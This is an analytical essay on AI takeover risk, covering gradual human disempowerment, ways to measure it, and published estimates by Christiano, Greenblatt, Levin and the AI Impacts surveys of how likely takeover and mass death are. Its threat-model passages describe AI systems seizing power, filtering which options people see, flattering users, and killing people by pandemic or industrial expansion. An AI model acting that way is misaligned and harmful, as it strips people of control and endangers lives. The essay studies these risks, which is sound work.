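Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans' share of resources shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which humans have less than before and may struggle to meet their needs. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the two can differ.

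An economy has a total income of 100. People receive and control 95, and AI systems control the other 5, which they reinvest without any human deciding how. After inflation, total income then grows by 8% a year and human income by 2.5%, while the human population stays the same.

| Year | Total income | Human income | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| 12 | 252 | 128 | 51% |
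| 30 | 1,006 | 199 | 20% |
| 60 | 10,126 | 418 | 4% |

After 30 years, people are on average twice as rich, and their incomes have risen every year. An assessor who looked at living standards would see steady progress. But suppose that people and AI systems each spend 1% of their income on influencing politics. People outspend AI systems 19 to 1 at the start, but by year 30 AI systems outspend people 4 to 1.

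Rising income may also overstate how well people are doing. The supply of land is fixed, so if people and AI systems each spend the same fraction of their income on it, the share of land that people can afford falls from 95% to 20%. People could have better phones and medicine but much less space. If AI systems bid up the price of food in the same way, relative disempowerment could become absolute for the poor, through the mechanism that Korinek and Stiglitz describe.

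### What each indicator would capture

Labour's share of income is the part of national income that goes to workers, and it indicates how much production still depends on them. It can be a misleading measure of human influence because the rest of the income also goes to people if people own the machines. Labour's share could fall from 60% to 5% while human owners received the other 95% and decided how to spend it. Humans as a group would still receive all the income, though most individuals might have lost nearly all of theirs. The share could also stay high for reasons unrelated to influence, for instance if a government subsidised jobs that nobody needed.

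Statistical offices already publish labour's share of income, but it can fall because of rising rents or weaker trade unions as well as AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. An analyst would still have to decide when income belongs to an AI system rather than to its owner, which is the point in dispute.

Another approach is to record who makes important decisions. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, proposes tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI systems handle. Boudreaux cares most about the trend, because each act of delegation may be sensible even if thousands of them together leave no human really deciding anything.

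The override rate is ambiguous on its own. Suppose a bank's loan officers reject 20% of the software's recommendations one year and 2% the next. The software may have improved, or the bank may have cut the time officers have for each case from thirty minutes to two. Recording that time helps to tell these explanations apart.

Neither number would reflect what Boudreaux calls agenda control, in which an AI system decides which options people see. A mayor might choose freely among five budgets each year, and often reject the software's top choice, without ever learning that the software had discarded 195 others. To detect this, someone would have to inspect the discarded options.

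Reversibility matters because a decision that people can undo leaves them with some influence. However, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains that a measure based only on whether an earlier state can still be reached may miss a loss of influence, because the state may be reachable only if somebody else brings it about. The paper favours a measure called empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and the resulting future states. Roughly, this is how much an observer could learn about what will happen by seeing what the person does.

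Suppose residents vote on whether to keep a road open, each result is equally likely, and the council always obeys. The vote then carries one bit of information about the outcome. If an AI planner takes over and follows the vote 75% of the time, this drops to about 0.19 bits. If the planner ignores the vote and decides by a fair coin flip, it drops to zero. Both outcomes are possible in all three cases, so a measure of reachability would show no change. Empowerment, however, doesn't account for the stakes, so a vote on the colour of a bench counts as much as a vote on going to war.

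A state's dependence on its citizens could mean the share of public revenue that comes from people's work, or the share of soldiers and officials who are human. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, compares a highly automated state with rentier states, which are funded largely by resources such as oil and so have less reason to respond to their citizens. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained democratic, so low dependence does not always make a government unresponsive. Tax statistics alone would not show whether citizens could still remove a government that spent public money badly.

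### Measurements from individual conversations

The most substantial data so far concern individuals rather than institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless the person needed it to avoid one of these failures, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered.

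Transcripts seldom show what people value or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form, the potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them almost unchanged. A few later regretted messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

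Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users gave feedback on between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over this period, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, since the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed. Users gave the conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that people don't always avoid tools that reduce their control. However, the ratings only reflect what users thought at the time.

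Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four connect the two kinds of disempowerment through competition. If teams of humans and AI systems outperform humans working alone, and the human members defer to the AI systems, important work may come to reflect human values less. The conversations don't test this because they contain no information about who wins contracts, sets budgets or writes laws. Nor does the rate of harmful chats show how quickly, if at all, an institution such as a tax office is being automated.

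*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a mathematical index for a person who takes advice from an AI system:

disempowerment = value attainable alone − expected value with the adviser

Both values refer to the goals the person had at the beginning. If someone could have achieved 60 alone and can expect 45 with the adviser, the index is 15. The index counts a benevolent adviser's help, so it can stay low while the person becomes much less able to manage without one. It also leaves out advisers who change what the person wants. The paper's theory is about individuals, so applying the index to a country would require specifying the country's initial goals and what it could have achieved without AI.

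There are proposals for institutions but little sign of results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment clearly, even for military systems alone. Armies keep unusually good records of who may authorise what, so if the concept is still unclear for them, it is unlikely to be clearer for a whole economy or culture.

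### Would the owners lose control too?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's rough notes on *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people may stop earning wages but doubts that humans as a group will become poor. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition between systems that are easy to copy might push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax that pay at more than 50% and give the money to people. The critic would therefore question the assumption in the example above that AI systems come to control income that belongs to nobody.

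On this view, human owners would also keep their influence over culture, because they would pay for most of it. The leaders of the main states and AI companies might number only a few dozen. If they had truthful AI advisers, the advisers would warn them before they lost power, and a group that small could agree to stop. The critic guesses, without giving a time horizon, that the disempowerment of all humans in a world where developers have learned to make AI systems do what they intend is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

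David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered Wilbin with historical examples in an interview. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power ended up as figureheads. These cases show that owners can lose their relative position without anyone confiscating their property. They are weaker evidence that all humans could lose control, since the aristocrats and kings lost it to other humans.

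Owners could also keep their property but lose effective control of it. The critic suggests that an investor could stay competitive by letting AI systems make as much money as possible without oversight. The investor would have a legal claim to the profits but would not know how the systems earned them. That may not matter if the systems are reliably loyal, but if they are slightly disloyal, the investor may not find out until trying to spend the money.

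Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that loyally represent individuals. However, Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that giving everyone such a delegate would not solve the problem, because companies and states would have them too, with more computing power behind them. At present, a large company relies on human thinking, so one clever person can sometimes outwit it. A cheap personal assistant might have no such chance against a company's best AI system. Companies' systems could also share information and act together more easily than millions of personal assistants with different aims.

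He imagines, for illustration, that individuals hold 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, while companies and states hold 20% each. If AI makes individuals twice as effective, and companies and states ten times as effective, the individuals' share falls to 120 ÷ 520, or 23%, although each of them can do more than before. How the bargaining would go is unknown. Kulveit's group tried to study negotiations between AI systems experimentally but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money.

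The critic also tried to construct the most plausible version of the scenario and found it more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones adapt their models. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and companies that sell such assistants grow faster. A minority insists on truthful advice, but its share of the economy shrinks. The approval ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data fit the first step of this scenario, but they don't show that customers would keep choosing flattery when their livelihoods were at stake.

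Much of the dispute is about whose influence counts. The critic would call a world run by a few AI owners a concentration of power, though everyone else may lose influence as completely as if AI systems were in charge. An assessor who defines the outcome as "humanity as a whole loses influence" would exclude this world, while one who asks about the median person would include it. Based on the critic's guess, this choice could change the estimate about tenfold.

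People have never had equal influence, which also raises doubts about the baseline. Most people in history could not vote, and plantation owners depended entirely on enslaved workers who had almost no say in anything. Being needed is therefore not enough to give people influence. Kulveit and colleagues' argument still holds in a weaker form, because even a cruel owner had a reason to keep workers alive, and workers who were free to strike could often win more than that. The loss of influence would be largest where people now have both votes and bargaining power.

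### Is the loss permanent?

The permanence of the loss is the least developed part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that their feedback loops only make matters worse and that people in their scenario slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people in real societies organise, resist and change their minds. He compares forecasts of AI to rumours that can ruin a sound bank if customers believe them and withdraw their money. People who expect AI to displace them may similarly act long before it does, and their reaction could slow, split or reverse the process.

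Jedlička's criticism is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss attempts to resist and give reasons why they might fail. But his point about evidence still holds, because they show how resistance could become harder, not that it would fail everywhere and forever. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either, and he expects it could bring major social conflict.

The critic argues that gradual disempowerment, unlike a sudden takeover, would give people time to study the problem and respond, with powerful AI to help them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that a gradual loss could instead be harder to stop, because each reduction in human control may be too small to notice before people have given up their authority. Both could be right about different institutions, since workers notice when they lose their jobs,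 but citizens may not notice that officials have stopped reading the reports they sign.

Indicators such as override rates and tax shares measure influence at one moment and cannot show whether people could regain it. Evidence that the loss is permanent would have to come from attempts to reverse it, for example whether an agency that had automated its casework could bring back human staff within a year, and at what cost. If several such attempts failed even though the public and the government wanted them to succeed, Kulveit and colleagues' claim would be much stronger.

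### Protecting human roles

Testing AI systems for hidden goals and containing any that misbehave are measures aimed at a violent takeover. They do little against gradual disempowerment, because the systems involved may pass every test. Kulveit and colleagues instead propose monitoring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support people. They also want faster and more representative democratic processes. Kulveit's own best guess is that AI representatives will not be enough without something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

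*Position* recommends a "token tax" on AI use, named after the small units of text that language models process. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. But a government that relied on this tax for its revenue would depend less on its citizens' work, as a rentier state does. The tax would protect people's incomes only while they had enough political power to insist on receiving the money, so they would also need a legal right to it that later governments could not easily cancel.

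The critic thinks that keeping humans in charge could be a grave mistake, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. Well-aligned AI systems might make decisions that serve people better, much as adults make the important decisions for a ten-year-old. An assessor who cares mainly about self-government would reject that argument even if the systems were trustworthy, because people would lack a child's expectation of eventually taking over.

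Even a government that wants to protect human roles could preserve them in name only. If a law required a human signature on every benefit decision, the agency could comply by giving one official 500 decisions to sign each day. To have any influence, the official would need time to read the cases, access to the options the software had rejected, and permission to say no without being punished for delays. These safeguards cost money, so a country or company without them would be cheaper to run. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competitive pressure to push people out.

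## Separate estimates for takeover, mass death and a ruined future

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people might live but have no say. Anyone who takes such futures seriously needs at least two probabilities, one for humans losing control and one for humans dying. In 2023, Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for these and other outcomes. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, and then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center to work on the same problem.

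### One person's answers to several questions

Christiano used "AI takeover" to mean a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. He did not assume that a takeover would kill anyone, and he thought the resulting future might not be terrible, though he expected it to be pretty bad on average. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

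| Outcome | Probability | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity's future is irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from takeover; 9% from mass death without a takeover; 15% in other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

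The three outcomes overlap, since a takeover that kills most people counts towards all of them.

Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people. Christiano did not state this figure, and it is slightly rough because the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. He thought nearly all the takeover risk fell within those ten years, but a takeover in year nine could still kill people in year fifteen. If counting such later deaths raised the 11% to 14%, the chance would be 14 ÷ 22, or 64%.

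The figures also imply that most of the ruined futures would leave most people alive. These outcomes account for 26 of the 46 percentage points, with 11 from takeovers without mass death and 15 from dystopias and other mistakes.

The 46% includes every case in which most people die without a takeover, as if such a disaster always ruined the future. By "most", Christiano meant more than half of humanity, and he acknowledged treating this as nearly the same as extinction. But if a war killed 60% of people, the survivors might rebuild. If survivors of such disasters always rebuilt, the total would be 37%.

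Christiano said his numbers have only half a significant figure, since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. The estimates account for people's efforts to prevent a bad outcome. Assuming no such effort, he put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50% instead of 15%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. The ten years begin whenever powerful AI arrives, so the figures are not probabilities of these outcomes by a calendar date such as 2040.

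Dividing one estimate by another can reveal disagreements that aren't visible in a single "probability of doom". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. His total is about a quarter of Christiano's 46%, but extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's total. Extinction within ten years of powerful AI can make up at most 43% (20 ÷ 46) of Christiano's.

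### How press reports merged the outcomes

Christiano published these estimates largely because some people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. Fortune (2023) quoted his interview with the podcast Bankless, in which he gave up to a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level and a 10% to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead. These figures correspond roughly to the 46% and the 11% in his written estimates.

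Headlines about the same interview used different figures. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) used the first, while Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the top of the second range. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* described the 50% as the chance that AI leads to humankind's doom. Christiano put the chance of even most humans dying at 20%, but many readers would take TechRadar's wording to mean a 50% chance that everyone dies.

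When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, he gave new estimates in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He added that "most people could die" if people permanently lost control of superintelligence.

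Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported this under a headline about extinction, though the statement does not mention extinction. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people* left the condition out of its headline but included it in the article. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, but it lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for human extinction alongside a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number may be higher only because it covers a broader set of outcomes.

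By November, Christiano had become more worried about the near future. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Christiano cited AI results in mathematics and computer science, and evidence that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

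*Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (El Diario de Sonora, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions in the sense that humans decide what happens on Earth today. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during such a transition or soon afterwards. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (Infobae, 2026) reports that he expected the actual chance to be much lower, because the industry would not go that fast, and that he called any figure a subjective opinion.

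*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by describing "a world-ending AI takeover over the next year or so" as a coin toss. The quotation later in the article has no such time limit and applies only to the fastest development. Wilkins also wrote that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death within months. Christiano's remark, quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), gives no date either. He said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This could be true over a lifetime even if the chance of dying in an AI accident were well below 50%, because other deaths are divided among heart disease, cancer and many smaller causes.

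Christiano's roughly even odds for careless development are close to the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover. Mainly the timing seems to have changed, since his 15% for the next three years equals his 2023 estimate for takeover by human-built AI over the whole period. The newer figures mostly concern takeover and loss of control, so they do not replace his estimates for mass death or a ruined future. Wilkins does quote maybe a 20% chance that, within a year, people cannot live normally "because you are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage". This matches the 20% from 2023, but it combines several outcomes and covers one year instead of ten.

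### If AI systems do take over, how many people die?

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. He defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power, and excludes cases where they gain it through deals with humans and largely honour those deals. This is narrower than Christiano's definition, which covers any case where AI governs the world, however that came about.

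Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover has about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and kills, on average, about 50% of the people now alive. He counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years of it. He counts people as dead in some cases where their minds continue, such as when someone is changed without consent into an extremely different person. He does not count a person who willingly becomes a digital copy as dead.

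| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by AI systems | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AI systems that want to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The struggle for power, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

If these causes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to extinction is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%, which is close to his rounded 25%. He estimates that an average of 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases. The expected death toll is therefore 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about 51% of people.

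How many people die in the struggle for power depends on how strong the AI systems are. A system far stronger than humanity could take over without killing many people, while a weaker one might use a pandemic to make its victory more certain. Failed attempts could also kill many people, especially if many rogue systems made them. A participant in the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought killing during the struggle was the most plausible route to near-total extinction, because a system only slightly smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles or a rival AI. Greenblatt replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that a patient system could gain power gradually. He also noted that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Other participants objected that coup leaders want a population to rule, which an AI system might not.

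Industrial expansion could kill people after the struggle was over. AI systems building factories and power stations on a huge scale might boil the oceans with waste heat or dismantle the biosphere for materials. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the systems had no motive to prevent it. But he estimates that keeping humans alive would delay the expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be less than a year. This would reduce the resources the systems could eventually reach in space by less than one billionth.

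A very weak motive might therefore be enough for AI systems to keep humans alive. They might care slightly about humans, perhaps because of their training. They might also expect something in return, for example from aliens who valued human survival and would trade with them. Greenblatt includes "acausal trade" in this kind of exchange, in which two parties who never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. AI systems with these motives might still destroy the environment and keep people in a shelter.

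He puts the chance that the systems have at least a weak motive at 85%. If they have one, he sees a 20% chance that it isn't enough, because the systems are impatient, because rival systems are racing one another, or because they never act on such a minor priority. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%. He raises this to about 75% because some systems might care a lot about humans and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people.

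### The case for extinction

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can't choose the goals an AI system acquires in training. They also argue that a superintelligent system could pursue almost any goal better by using the matter and energy that keep people alive, and that people would be unable to stop it. They therefore predict both that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would take over and that the takeover would kill everyone.

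Greenblatt's estimates conflict with the second claim. He agrees that an all-powerful system with no reason to spare people would kill them, but thinks it would probably have a reason. Slight concern for people might not save them, depending on what it means to care slightly. A critic in the discussion pointed out that one billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy. An AI system that prefers humans to no humans, but prefers a galaxy to humans, would take the galaxy every time. The critic compared this to shopping: someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 does not spend 1% of the budget on apples.

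Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. People often have this kind of concern. He doubted that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The critic thought this kind of concern was a poor fit for AI systems trained by trial and error with rewards, and added that a system might have many other slight preferences about what to do with the Earth, most of which would kill humans.

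The estimate depends heavily on what a superintelligent system would want, and neither side has direct evidence about that. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's site thought there was at most a 10% to 15% chance that AI systems would care even slightly. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, and keeping his 20% chance that a weak motive fails, lowers his combined estimate from 68% to 10%. Extinction would then be the likely result of a takeover unless the systems decided not to expand.

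In the discussion, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to about 35%. He also raised his estimate of the chance of something like extinction, apparently by the same route, to about 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, the overall chance of extinction after a takeover would rise from about 22% to 32%. Part of the increase came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

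### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who also disagrees with Greenblatt, expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or almost all of them. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or only a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions. These figures do not assume a takeover; if one happens, he expects about 89% of people to die.

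Levin gives several reasons for thinking intermediate outcomes unlikely. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back desperately, so they would either stop the system early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Societies also tend to limit deaths until their defences fail, after which deaths rise steeply, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. He adds that most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue system would work out how many galaxies it would lose by sparing people, since AI systems that defy humans today usually do so when they lapse into a confused or malicious persona.

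The argument about resistance is the strongest of these, though it is weaker if the AI systems already hold effectively all power, as Greenblatt assumes. The airliner comparison is weak because passengers share one cabin, while humanity is spread across a planet. A collapse of defences doesn't have to kill nearly everyone either. If a disaster that would have killed 1% of people kills 20 times as many, that is 20%, which falls in the middle range that Levin considers unlikely.

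His 89% also depends on which cases count as takeovers. He doesn't show the calculation, but one can reproduce the figure by assuming that takeover occurs in exactly the cases where more than 1% of people die. If half of humanity dies in the average intermediate case, the expected share of people who die in a takeover is (29 + 4) ÷ (29 + 8), or 89%. But some takeovers might kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 20 of the remaining 63 percentage points, the share would fall to about 33 ÷ 57, or 58%, not far from Greenblatt's 50%. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from the definition of takeover.

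The table separates estimates that assume a takeover from those that do not.

| Assessor | Without assuming a takeover | Given a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2023) | 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 50% chance that most humans die (implied) |
| Greenblatt | Not estimated in his notes | 25% chance of extinction; 50% of people die on average |
| Levin | 29% chance of extinction or near-extinction | 89% of people die on average |

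Greenblatt's 25% is conditional on a takeover and Levin's 29% is not, so comparing them requires Greenblatt's probability of a takeover. A published summary of an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), gives roughly 35% to 40% for some form of takeover by 2040. If the summary is accurate and uses the same definition as his notes, his estimates imply about a 9% to 10% chance of extinction caused by a takeover before 2040, a third of Levin's figure. Levin's figure has no date, which could account for some of the gap.

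### When the expected death toll changes a decision

Greenblatt argues that, on typical worldviews, these disagreements should rarely change what people do. He thinks a takeover would remove humans from power and probably make the long-term future much worse, whether it killed 25% of people or 90%, and whether the chance of extinction was 10% or 90%. Levin agrees, and Christiano said in 2023 that the chance of everyone dying mattered but had little effect on his own priorities.

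The claim holds for people who care mostly about the long-term future. Suppose someone assigns a badness of 100 to humanity losing control forever, and a further 5 to the death of everyone now alive. A takeover that kills 25% of people then has a badness of 101.25, and one that kills 90% has 104.5, which is about 3% worse. For someone who counts only deaths, the second takeover is 3.6 times as bad.

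Even people who count only deaths can sometimes ignore the difference between the two estimates. If a takeover has a 10% chance, the expected toll is about 200 million deaths under the lower estimate and 720 million under the higher one. A cheap safety test that noticeably reduced the risk would be worth requiring in either case.

The claim fails when two uses of money are closer in value. Suppose that a billion dollars could either reduce the chance of takeover by 0.01 percentage points or fund a health programme that saves one life for every $3,000, or about 333,000 lives in total. Reducing the risk would save 200,000 lives in expectation if a takeover kills 25% of people, and 720,000 if it kills 90%. Someone who counted only people alive today would therefore choose differently depending on the death toll.

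It can also fail when a government decides how fast to develop AI. Suppose that releasing a system a year earlier would save 1% of humanity from disease but add 2 percentage points to the chance of takeover. If a takeover kills 25% of people, the added risk kills 0.5% of humanity in expectation, so early release saves lives overall. If a takeover kills 90%, expected deaths rise to 1.8% of humanity, more than early release saves. At Greenblatt's own estimate of 50%, expected deaths equal the lives saved. Anyone who also gave weight to humanity's loss of control would be less willing to release the system early.

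The value of measures that would reduce deaths without preventing a takeover depends as much on the cause of death as on the number of deaths. Vaccines and protective equipment could save many people if the main danger were a pandemic released during the struggle for power, but they would be useless if expanding industry boiled the oceans. Training AI systems to care at least slightly about humans might reduce deaths from industrial expansion, but Greenblatt doubts that slight concern would prevent many deaths during the struggle for power.

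A government losing a conflict with an AI system would have to decide whether to surrender. If the system would spare people who surrendered, fighting on could cause deaths that surrender would have prevented. But if it would kill everyone anyway, even a small chance of winning would justify fighting on.

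## The AI Impacts surveys: one question for extinction and disempowerment together

The best-known surveys of AI researchers combine extinction and disempowerment in a single question, whereas Christiano gave separate probabilities for mass death and for losing control. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Since 2022, it has asked researchers how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

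### Who answered which question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 survey, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They had working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Of these, 2,778 (15%) responded. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at two of those venues, and 738 (17%) responded.

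Nearly everyone answered two questions about catastrophe. One asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other, near the end of the survey, was one of three versions of the compound question, assigned at random. The general version was about "future AI advances". The loss-of-control version was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version added a time limit to the general one.

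| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Compound outcome, AI in general | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Compound outcome, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Compound outcome, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean for the general version was 16.2%, about three times the median, because some people gave very high answers. The mean for "extremely bad" effects was 9%.

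AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 1,580 respondents were about a tenth of the people contacted. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for the compound outcome, from 1,489 answers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1% and 25%, apparently for the same survey.

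The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became twice as worried. The 1,489 answers come from 94% of the respondents, so they probably combine several versions of the question, unless everyone received the same one. In 2023, about 47% of all the answers to the three versions were 10% or higher. The combined median would have doubled if just another 4% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%.

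### Two respondents with the same answer

Suppose Ana is certain humanity will survive, but sees a 20% chance that AI systems will permanently take away people's say over their future, which she considers as bad as extinction. Ben is certain that humans will stay in charge for as long as they exist, but sees a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. Both answer 20%. If each became certain of the outcome they fear, both would answer 100%, even though only Ben would expect humanity to die out.

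The answers therefore give only an upper limit for extinction. A person's probability of extinction cannot be higher than their probability of extinction or disempowerment without contradiction, so the median probability of extinction among the 1,321 people who answered the general version is at most 5% and could be zero.

The word "similarly" causes another problem. Suppose Chen makes the same forecast as Ana but thinks a comfortable life without control is much better than death. He might not count that future as "similarly severe", and would then answer 0%. Their answers would differ by 20 percentage points, although they disagree only about how to classify that future.

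Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she chose the broad wording because she was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. She says it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the fraction is low, since several respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about problems other than extinction. She adds that "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

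The 2023 survey asked separately about one loss of influence, and 47% of respondents said that AI leaving most people economically powerless deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. But Grace and colleagues point out that people may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible, so this figure can't be used to divide up the compound probability. A simple follow-up question, such as "How much of the probability you just gave is for everyone dying?", would divide it.

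### A narrower question with a higher median

If humans lose control of AI systems and die out as a result, AI advances have caused human extinction. The loss-of-control version therefore describes a subset of the outcomes in the general version, so nobody should consistently give it a higher probability. But the median was 10% for the loss-of-control version and 5% for the general version. The medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022, although only 162 and 149 people, respectively, answered the two versions that year.

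Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Random assignment should make the groups similar, but they can still differ by chance. In 2023, 51% of one group and 47% of the other gave a probability of 10% or more. With samples of this size, a gap of four percentage points could well be due to chance.

Rounding makes the gap look much larger, because people tend to answer 5% or 10%, and seldom 7%. If 53 of 100 respondents answer 5% or less and 47 answer 10% or more, the median is 5%. If four of them then move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. Adding the 100-year limit changed the share answering 10% or more by more than this, from 47% to 41%, but the median stayed at 5%.

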